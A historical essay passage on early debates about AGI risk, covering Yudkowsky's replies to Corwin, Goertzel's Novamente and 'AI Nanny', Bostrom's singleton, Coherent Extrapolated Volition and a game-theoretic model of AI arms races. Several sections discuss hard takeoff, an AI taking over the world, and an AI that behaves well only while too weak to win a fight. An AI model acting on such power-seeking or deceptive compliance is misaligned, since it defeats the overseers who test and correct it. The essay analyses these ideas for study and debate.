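The third assumption worried him more. Governments might refuse to leave such a technology in private hands. Several projects might succeed at about the same time, leaving A2I2 as one competitor among many. He also saw no reason to think that running the AI would require special hardware or its inventors' experience, so pirates, spies and reverse engineers could copy it. These dangers could make the company's position "very tenuous indeed". He still believed that A2I2 had a privileged position and would keep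 it until other projects had comparable theory, technology and talent.

Corwin expected AI to develop through a series of plateaus. Early products would be limited, but later ones would create a new category of work between conventional software and human judgement. These tasks would be too general or too expensive to program step by step, but not difficult enough to need a person. As AI became cheaper and more capable, the category would expand into the work of both software and people. He had no evidence for how long this profitable period would last. He admitted that he didn't know how to defend AI research to a venture capitalist who mainly wanted money. He thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to make up lucrative uses for designs he didn't yet have.

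### The missing decade

Yudkowsky answered on 29 December that Corwin had written an essay on the economics of AI without mentioning recursive self-improvement. If AI improved only as fast as humans built better computers, he wrote, there could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". But an AI might become able to improve its own design while still below human level, and if it then took off immediately, that decade would not happen.

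An AI could also take off after absorbing the internet, or after a commercial success. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that earned a billion dollars, after which the company's directors bought it a new supercomputer and it went "FOOM". The profits would then pay for the takeoff that ended the market. An investor who expected ten years of sales might get only one year, and the money might be worthless by then.

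Yudkowsky's own theory of intelligence included plateaus, but they appeared on a graph of ability against hardware, efficiency and knowledge. On a graph of ability against time, a self-improving AI could pass through several of them quickly, as in the "sharp snap" he had predicted in 1998. He still had no estimate of how large each improvement would be. His argument showed that Corwin couldn't simply assume the decade, but it didn't show that the decade was unlikely.

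### How investors change a project

Yudkowsky also thought that arguing with investors was dangerous in itself. He wrote that people's beliefs shift towards whatever questions others keep asking them, even if those are the wrong questions. As an example, he said he had heard over and over as a child that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He became so used to arguing against this that he later believed every superintelligence would be benevolent.

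A researcher who needs venture capital has to answer questions about revenue. He develops clever arguments that AI can make money, and both he and the investors come to believe them. Venture capitalists don't ask whether somebody will build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together" a dangerous one, so he stops asking too. Corwin had set aside safety and the fastest possible takeoffs as unhelpful "in this kind of planning". Yudkowsky asked why anyone should help with a plan that left them out, and doubted that safety could be added later.

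He found a related mistake in how Corwin handled uncertainty. Corwin had written that AI would "most likely" redefine human activity, and Yudkowsky complained that people who say such things to investors then hedge every later step to sound reasonable. He compared them to someone betting on a coin that may be biased. To put numbers on his example, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the coin is weighted to land heads nine times in ten. The chance that it is weighted and lands heads three times running is 0.6 × 0.9³, or about 44 per cent. Applying the 60 per cent again at every toss gives (0.6 × 0.9)³, or about 16 per cent. Yudkowsky's rule was to count the doubt once, when deciding how much a scenario matters, and then plan for the scenario as if it were certain.

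Corwin feared that thieves would copy the AI and take the profits, but Yudkowsky thought "tenuous" was a strange word for the uncontrolled spread of something that could wipe out the world. He said a thief could not easily turn a Friendly AI to another purpose, just as someone who stole the manuscript of *The Lord of the Rings* could not change its hero without being a good enough author to rewrite the book. But he conceded that thieves might still blow up the world by trying.

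### "Few people with no money"

Corwin doubted that nonprofits such as the Singularity Institute were better suited to the work, though he expected someone to say so. He wrote that AI was not something to be solved quickly or "with few people with no money". In his view, the field was still young and needed huge amounts of research and data, and people needed reasons to join and fund the projects.

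Yudkowsky replied that if building AI required many people, Corwin should find a way to do it safely with many people. He said that a different gap in the Institute's plan did not excuse the gap in Corwin's. He argued that a project could be better than all the others and still kill everyone, so it had to be adequate, "which is much harder". He also claimed that researchers had already gathered more data than a person could absorb in a lifetime, and that the fraction he had studied was enough for him.

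He then argued that nobody can say how hard a problem is before knowing exactly how to solve it, so a baffled researcher can't estimate how many people it will take. This is a fair criticism of Corwin, but it applies equally to the Institute. A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had decided that a small private team could probably build a seed AI, though he didn't know how to build one then either.

He bet that Corwin's essay would not raise much money for A2I2.

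### What happened to A2I2

A2I2 completed its first AGI engine in 2008 and began to sell products based on it. In 2009 Voss founded SmartAction, which automated telephone calls for businesses. CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai* describes SmartAction's product as the first call-centre technology based on AGI. Voss said more modestly in an interview with Faggella, *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, that callers hated talking to computers and that his system would make them "hate it less".

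Voss told Faggella that programming human knowledge directly into a system always produces good results sooner and more cheaply than having it learn. A company with customers therefore keeps choosing the narrow solution. He said in Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* that sales had helped validate his approach but had "totally shifted focus" to particular customers' needs, and that AGI research, the original goal, "was essentially halted". Early in 2014 he formed a separate company to resume it.

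The need for money distorted the project, as Yudkowsky had predicted, but not in the way he had feared. Customers kept A2I2 busy with telephone calls, which delayed any dangerous machine it might have built. He had expected investors to make researchers forget about safety as they raced to build one.

### Novamente's baby minds

Ben Goertzel, who had suggested in 2003 that Hibbard and the Institute were imagining different takeoffs, had a similar problem. He had been chief technology officer of Webmind, an AI company with more than 120 employees, and founded Novamente in 2001. By 2008, according to Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008), Novamente had more than 20 staff, and its past and current clients included the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control.

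Goertzel hoped to create a simple, childlike mind and teach it. In 2007 Novamente agreed to supply AI characters for online virtual worlds such as Second Life. It planned to begin with virtual pets and move on to talking parrots and babies. Goertzel told The Escapist that he had both research and business reasons for this. He thought clever pets would probably sell well, and he told UgoTrade (2007) that large numbers of customers would teach them things.

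The products and the research were meant to support each other, but Goertzel (2010) wrote that Novamente had implemented only about 40 per cent of his design, and had chosen those parts largely for their value to its application projects rather than as a basis for AGI. He added that 40 per cent of a brain doesn't provide 40 per cent of a whole brain's abilities.

There were obstacles besides money, though Goertzel often spoke as if there were none. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", a forecast that depended on people really trying. At the Singularity Summit three years later, he said that seven years were left, according to The New Atlantis (2009). Neither he nor anyone else met the 2016 deadline.

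### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had closer ties to the Singularity Institute than Corwin did. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's software. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, but OpenCog was the only project he directed there. He gave up the title after the Institute decided OpenCog no longer fitted its aims, and stayed on as an adviser.

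In October 2010, some of the Institute's supporters filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everyone. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, responded to the belief behind these comments. The Scary Idea, as he defined it, was that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, is highly likely to end the human race. He could find no clear argument for this anywhere, so he assembled one from things he had heard:

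1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift away from them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it begins with a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce a machine that doesn't respect our right to exist.

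Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He later said this premise was irrelevant anyway, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He planned to give an AGI friendly goals and a roughly human way of thinking, then raise it carefully and make it part of society.

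He rejected the second premise because human values had changed throughout history and already took many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust. But those changes occurred among people, who share most of their biology and depend on one another, so they are weak evidence about whether human values would survive in a machine that has neither constraint.

Goertzel's third premise was that a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He thought a toddler-level AGI wouldn't be smart enough to redesign itself, and he expected progress from there to be fairly gradual. His view of what came afterwards was closer to Yudkowsky's. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Goertzel expected the step from human-level AGI to a world-changing singularity to take years, not decades.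 He was therefore counting on learning what he needed during the gradual early stage, before progress sped up.

He said he had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was. That would depend on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

These answers are enough to reject "highly likely", but they don't make the risk small. If a hard takeoff had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and a 50 per cent chance of ending badly if it did, the total risk would be 25 per cent. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. He weighed this against the people who die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and against the danger of facing nanotechnology and biotechnology without its help. He was more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs as weapons than about a takeoff.

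### Learning from young machines

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof would depend on our present understanding of physics, which might change. It would also need a mathematical definition of "safety" or "friendliness", and people mostly understand these ideas through experience. He also suspected that any powerful mind running on a realistic amount of hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals while improving itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

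He proposed learning by experiment instead. Researchers would first build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters, scientists' assistants and robot maids, and develop a theory by studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create a limited machine to watch over the world.

This is how engineers usually learn about a new technology, and it would probably catch many faults. If an AGI mistreats people in a video game, its builders learn about the problem with little harm done. But the method works only if young systems behave as they will when they are more capable. In his 2003 argument with Hibbard, Yudkowsky had described an AI that behaves well only because it is too weak to win a fight. A toddler AGI of that kind would pass every test, and a theory based on its behaviour would be wrong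 about the most important case, when the AGI is strong enough to win.

The plan also required everyone else to wait while a company studied its robot maids, and the company could only hope that its competitors would. Goertzel admitted that someone might take the early systems and hastily build a superhuman one.

### The dialogue of 2012

Other readers wanted the Institute to set out its case. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong contributor asked it to state its probabilities and show how it had reached them. The Institute still hadn't done so when Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated the matter in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*.

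Goertzel recalled that in 2010 Anna Salamon of the Institute had told his students at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI created without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she used the argument about random minds. When he objected, she fell back on the claim that the risk was not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he'd had much the same conversation over the years with five other people connected to the Institute, including Yudkowsky. He asked the Institute to abandon the Scary Idea, prove it, or admit it was an intuition.

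Muehlhauser partly agreed. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to work through the argument and write up whatever he still believed afterwards. The admission was embarrassing for an organisation that put so much emphasis on rationality, but it doesn't show that the idea was false. Goertzel also admitted that he had no rigorous argument for some of his own views.

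The most important of those views concerned goals. Goertzel imagined a superintelligence that wanted to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and doubted that a highly intelligent system would keep it. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real mind would also depend on unconscious processes that might lead it away from such a goal. Muehlhauser didn't know what harmony with the Cosmos meant. He shared Yudkowsky's later view that intelligence can serve any goal, and argued that a machine that wanted Mickey Mouse shapes would keep wanting them, since changing its goal would lead to fewer of them.

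Muehlhauser's argument works for a machine that chooses all its actions according to what serves its goal. Goertzel may have been right that real minds don't choose so consistently. But if a machine's goals can drift, they can also drift away from good ones, and Goertzel gave no reason to expect them to drift towards goals that are good for humans.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel made his most ambitious proposal, a machine that would oversee the world for up to 200 years while people worked out how to create a good singularity. It would limit the singularity to what More had called a "Surge". The proposal required that the machine's goals not drift at all.

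The Nanny would be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its programming would include these goals and limits:

- not to change its own goals, or increase its intelligence quickly
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- to prevent any technology that threatened its work
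- to avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- to listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misreading its instructions
- to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel reasoned that nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that its advance would let smaller groups do more damage with less skill. He thought governments were too slow to watch them all. He also thought a permanent halt would be undesirable, and that a Nanny would probably be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly through unlimited self-improvement. He disliked this conclusion because he hated bosses and bureaucracies, but he thought the Nanny, like government, was "odious" and apparently necessary. In an academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered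 a Nanny that would prevent a singularity forever.

A company might build the Nanny, but Goertzel saw only two ways to install it. Either the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they did, or one party would assert power "without asking everybody else's permission". Goertzel also addressed the worry that the developers would secretly program the machine to obey them. He answered that others would then probably capture and torture them for the password, which gave them a reason not to do it. An open, international and democratic project would reduce the danger. But the threat of torture deters only developers who can be caught, and developers who secretly commanded the Nanny would be very hard to catch.

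*Nanny AI* summarises a technical objection from Muehlhauser and Salamon, who suspected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI, so it would not save much time. Goertzel replied that the Nanny would not rewrite itself radically, so the hardest problem, how to keep its goals the same through such changes, would not arise. Muehlhauser expected any advanced AI to want to improve itself, because that would help it achieve its other goals.

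Even if Goertzel was right about self-improvement, the builders would still have to explain to the machine what counts as a threat, a majority or an open mind. He had rejected provable safety partly because such ideas are hard to define. He conceded that the Nanny might misread even the instruction to consider that it was misreading its instructions, and he answered only "Oops" to the possibility that someone would discover a fatal flaw after it started.

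He also gave two different accounts of whether machines would keep their goals. He told Muehlhauser that intelligent machines might naturally drift away from the goals their makers gave them. But when people feared that the Nanny would become a tyrant, he said that a machine built to pursue certain goals had no reason to change them. He could reply that drift affects only stupid goals, or machines free to modify themselves. But he attributed the drift to unconscious processes that he thought any real mind would need, and the Nanny would have 200 years to drift.

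In Shapira's more recent debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel argued for faster development by many independent groups. That approach is closer to how he had always worked than the Nanny was.

### Corwin's assumptions in 2026

AI has affected the economy before transforming everything else, so Corwin's first assumption was correct. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic put its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $14 billion, up from the figure of about $1 billion it had given for the beginning of 2025. The largest AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Much of that revenue comes from the kind of work Corwin described, such as drafting text, answering customers and writing routine code, which was too varied for conventional software but did not always need an expert.

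But OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they earned in 2025, because each new model needed more computing power than the last. Corwin had said he couldn't promise a venture capitalist a profit, and the companies that proved him right about the industry also went years without one. Their early investors gained mostly because later investors paid more for the shares.

It is too early to say whether the stable period will last. OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT in February 2023, so less than four years have passed of the decade that Yudkowsky called a nice fantasy. Some of the events that he thought might set off a takeoff have already happened. AI systems have absorbed much of the internet and earned far more than a billion dollars, and companies have bought them enormous new supercomputers. None of this has produced the runaway he described, but he was talking about an AI that had crossed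 a threshold for improving itself, and today's systems may not have reached it. As in his supercomputer example, companies spend the income from one generation of AI on building the next.

Corwin was also right that a few people without money would not be enough. The leading developers employ thousands, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital. Yudkowsky answered that a project with many people must find a way to be safe with many people, and this applies to all of these developers.

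The developers' privileged position has been only partly secure. Corwin saw no reason to think AI would need specialised hardware, but training the most capable models now takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. Even so, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would be a modern version of the reverse-engineering Corwin discussed.

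Finished models are easier to copy than to create. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Spies of the kind Corwin wrote about also exist. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about its AI computers while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

Governments have so far interfered less with ownership than Corwin feared. The United States has left its leading AI developers in private hands, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions lost chip manufacturers some customers but gave American AI developers some protection from the rivals Corwin had expected to catch up.

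## One ruler or many: the singleton, extrapolated volition and arms races, 1998-2016

Corwin saw a lead in AI as a source of profit. If one project reached superintelligence well before the others, its lead could also give it power over everyone else. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom had considered how a superintelligence might use such power, and disputed the claim that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity.

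### The track hypothesis

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Its technology would let it reshape the world to suit those values. Predicting the distant future would therefore require knowing what the most influential people will value at about the time someone builds the first superintelligence.

Bostrom used the word "attractor" for the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever a given set of values favours. He suggested, in what he called the track hypothesis, that once events began to move towards one attractor, they would continue until they reached it. If the superintelligence's creators cared only about pleasure, for example, it would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach to produce the most pleasure. Bostrom conceded that we might be unable to work out what that arrangement would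 look like, or imagine how it would feel to live in it.

He rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel against its original purpose and choose a worthier one. He thought such a tendency was at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it. (His better-known example of a machine that makes paperclips dates from 2003.) Yudkowsky took about four more years to reach the same conclusion.

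The track hypothesis holds only if one set of values wins. Two equally powerful superintelligences with different values would have to fight or bargain, and the world might settle somewhere between their attractors. In the same comment, Bostrom mentioned that several agents might compete, but he suspected there might not be several.

### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) named this possibility a "singleton" and defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and land allocation. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

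The definition covers a wide range of arrangements:

- a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship
- a superintelligent machine that nobody else can threaten or obstruct
- an upload who becomes superintelligent and takes over the world
- many separate societies that have all come to accept the same basic values
- a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that everyone else has a reason to adopt it

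A singleton could leave people free to pursue their own aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom imagined a machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that people would hardly notice in daily life.

He argued that every singleton could solve problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve together. It could stop arms races and prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors used up the resources they were competing for, an outcome Hanson had predicted in a mathematical model. It could also stop a small group from using a decisive technology against everyone else, and stop evolution from favouring creatures whose lives nobody would want.

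The main danger is that if a singleton turned out badly, a whole civilisation would go bad with it. In a world of many states, a country that ruins its economy may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to them or copy their successful ideas. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and it might last forever because better surveillance and mind control could let it suppress every internal challenge. Trying to create one by force could start a war, though Bostrom added that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

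If each government had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, a single world government would carry a 10 per cent chance of tyranny for everyone. With ten independent governments, the chance that all of them become tyrannies would be one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does would be about 65 per cent. Ten governments would therefore be much safer if a tyranny could harm only its own citizens, but much more dangerous if a single tyranny could destroy or conquer the rest.

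Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the growth of human organisations from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend is less steady than his summary suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because empires broke up. Bostrom also argued that a catastrophe might persuade people to accept a common authority, as the world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Or an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology might use it to stop anyone else from catching up.

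The definition of a singleton is so broad that it covers both a shared moral code and a dictator with a superintelligence, so someone could agree with Bostrom's prediction and still know very little about what life would be like. The dictator is the more urgent possibility if a takeoff is fast, since the leading project would have to be far enough ahead to stop its rivals before they finished. Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued on their blog about whether any one project could get that far ahead.

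### The case for competing powers

Several participants in the 1998 discussion had already argued against concentrating power, or doubted that it was possible. Alexander Chislenko hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind", in which many kinds of agent would pursue different goals and coordinate without coercion. He feared the alternative, a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", named after the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species. He wanted researchers to prepare for the better outcome by studying contracts, secure communication and systems of many interacting programs. His own project, Hypereconomy, was a model of an economy in which independent agents traded knowledge and information about what they valued.

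The novelist David Brin argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people holding one another accountable. A singleton would remove much of that accountability because, by definition, nobody could threaten its supremacy. Its own constitution might still restrain it, but only if the singleton continued to obey it.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford doubted that a small group could escape the rest of humanity. He wrote that even people far beyond us mentally would need power and supplies, and would have to protect themselves from "outraged humanity". He thought physical power would still depend on dealing with everyone else. This argument is close to More's about the slow physical world, and it would stop applying once the leading AI had its own factories, energy and defences.

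Chislenko and Brin had good reasons to want competition, but competitors can restrain one another only while their power is roughly equal. That balance might last through a slow takeoff, but a fast one could destroy it. Even if a market protected superintelligences from one another, it might not protect ordinary humans, who would have very little to trade.

### What humanity would want

By 2004, Yudkowsky no longer expected a superintelligence to discover the right goals, and he didn't trust programmers to write them down. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He meant the proposal for a world in which the first superintelligence could do almost anything.

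Yudkowsky began with a man named Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and "extrapolation" for working out what that is.

The AI would extrapolate what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The third condition matters when people's desires conflict with their principles. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

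"Coherent" means that the AI would act where these improved wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

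Yudkowsky intended all this as a starting point, which he called the "initial dynamic". The AI's first important job would be to work out what humanity wanted in place of the initial dynamic. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a legislature, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. He hoped this would let humanity correct the programmers' mistakes.

He said in the essay itself that it was already obsolete. His complaint was that he had mixed up rules for the initial dynamic with rules for a pleasant world to live in, and he now thought that the rules about how much agreement the AI needed belonged mostly in the second group. He kept the central idea, although LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that he almost immediately considered the idea obsolete. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still presents it as a goal for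 a very advanced AI, but only for people who are "extremely confident" that they can make an AI pursue something so complicated.

### Would anyone still have a reason to fight?

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's first instructions. In 2003 he had told Hibbard that there was nothing to fight over, because nobody knew how to give an AI the values they chose. In the new essay he also considered what would happen if somebody did know how.

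People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers built an AI. He first answered that the solar system would fill with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as other careless programmers might fill it with tiny smiling faces. He then imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were brilliant enough to control an AI and humble enough to fear that their own errors might ruin the future of Islam.

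These programmers ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would ignore them. They need advice he could accept, and the best way to persuade him is to show that he would want them to follow it too. So they tell him not to trust his present beliefs, and to ask what he would think if he knew more and had thought for longer. They would like him to consult only Muslims, but he won't agree, so they tell him to consult the whole world. Yudkowsky concluded that both sides should follow this advice.

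Yudkowsky used a similar rule for an imaginary man named Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky said he would delete advisers' names from their advice before reading it. Dennis could then recommend a general principle, but not himself. The philosopher John Rawls had used a related test, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it.

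The argument gives cautious rivals something they could agree on, but it doesn't apply to people who simply want to rule or are certain that they are right. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. The agreement is also fragile, because it is easiest to keep while nobody knows how it will turn out. Al-Qaeda's programmers would accept the process because they would expect everyone who knew more to become a Muslim, while programmers with other beliefs would expect a different result, and they can't all be right. Yudkowsky recognised the problem, and wrote that if the terrorists had to check the outcome in advance, he would want many safeguards to stop them from interfering.

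Rivals might also race for reasons unrelated to values. Two projects could promise to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes, yet each could believe the other was incompetent or lying.

### Whose wishes, and who checks the programmers?

Yudkowsky expected people to enjoy arguing about what humanity would want so much that they would neglect the technical work. He therefore required anyone who wanted to speculate about the outcome on SL4 to donate to the Singularity Institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for the right to speculate until the singularity. People could still point out problems for free.

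Yudkowsky himself asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people turned out to be kind after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. They might also take away the minority's vote. He called this "a real possibility", and a questioner named Christian Rovner was troubled that nothing in the design ruled it out.

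Yudkowsky replied that a bill of rights would have to come from somebody's judgement. If the programmers wrote one, they would impose their own morality on everyone else. He expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Rovner, who realised during the exchange that he was a libertarian, wanted people to have power over themselves but not over others. Yudkowsky answered that a collective process could later choose to give every individual that freedom, but a process based on individual wishes could never become a collective one.

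His answer does not address the possibility that a majority could exclude the other 20 per cent and make that decision permanent, so a collective process can also be irreversible. Those who have no say at the start face similar difficulties. The process would begin with the humans alive at the time, who would decide whether to include chimpanzees. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate infants only from their existing minds, because an infant might not want to grow into an ordinary human. But his alternative would let adults decide what an infant should become.

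Samantha Atkins asked whether a few people might have a better vision than the majority. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would need somebody's standard to recognise a better vision, and that extrapolation was meant to discover what most people would believe if they were wiser. She also asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of relying on an AI. He replied that the AI would give people time to grow up. Goertzel later made a similar claim for his AI Nanny.

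The programmers would keep a great deal of influence, because they would have to define "volition" before the AI could calculate it. Yudkowsky admitted that their choices could have a huge effect on the future, and he proposed some limits. The programmers could turn the AI off, but not steer it towards an outcome they liked. If the first version failed, they could try at most two others, since choosing freely among many versions would amount to choosing the future.

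They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But Yudkowsky pointed out that Americans of 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying, including interracial marriage. A judge from our own time might reject a better future for equally bad reasons, or approve a terrible one by mistake.

All these limits work only if the programmers follow them. They would choose the judge, and outsiders couldn't confirm which instructions the AI had received. Even if the AI found that humanity's wishes didn't agree and turned itself off as planned, the next project could still build a superintelligence with worse instructions.

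### Arms control and intelligence explosions

Governments have even less reason than private researchers to trust a rival's promises. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered whether regulation could slow AI development. Several writers wanted such regulation because an intelligence explosion might leave humans no time to deliberate or supervise. Others replied that countries would compete and the rules would fail, as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons and how those differences affect the comparison.

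Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described some of these differences in an outline for a later paper. They first considered the value of a small lead. A country with slightly better drones can't dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons, but an intelligence explosion would speed up the development of every weapon at once. If research became a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would be worth fifty years of ordinary progress, about the difference between an army of 1895 and one of 1945. They thought a gap of many technological generations might allow the leader to disarm its nuclear rivals safely.

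A lead of several months is not hard to imagine. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it.

A second difference is the danger of an accident during development. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely. There is therefore little historical evidence about whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon because it might really kill everyone. The winner of an AI race would receive most of the benefits, while the whole world would share the risk. Shulman and Armstrong also warned that the most optimistic or careless countries would be more likely to take the lead.

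These dangers give states more reason to reach an agreement than they had with nuclear weapons, but the agreement would be harder to enforce. Nuclear bombs need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas Shulman and Armstrong expected AI research to need only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor both throughout each country. Sanctions might also come too late, because a country that broke the treaty in secret could become too powerful to punish.

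The scarcity of chip factories has since made inspection somewhat easier, but the enforcement problem remains. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty lists sanctions and asset restrictions as the first response to a state that tries to build superintelligence. If other methods fail, the treaty would recognise a right to carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. States could then act before a violator becomes too strong, but attacking a nuclear power's data centre might start a war.

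Shulman and Armstrong suggested another solution. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could form something like a singleton, enforce safety rules on everyone and "go slow" afterwards. This plan still requires somebody to win the first part of the race safely, and an agreement was supposed to prevent that part.

The outline dealt only with states. A reader asked in a comment whether companies might have an arms race too, mentioning an IBM brain project and joking that humanity might be "destroyed by big blue", IBM's nickname. Companies have since built most of the leading systems.

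### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

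A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Teams differ widely in skill when μ is large, so a team gains little by taking risks. When μ is small, skill matters less, and a team can greatly improve its chances by cutting precautions.

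Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

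*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams take full precautions.

In one of the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses more safety the more capable it is. In the other, all teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second most capable team.

| What teams know | Winner's safety, up to a maximum of 1 | Probability of disaster |
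|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
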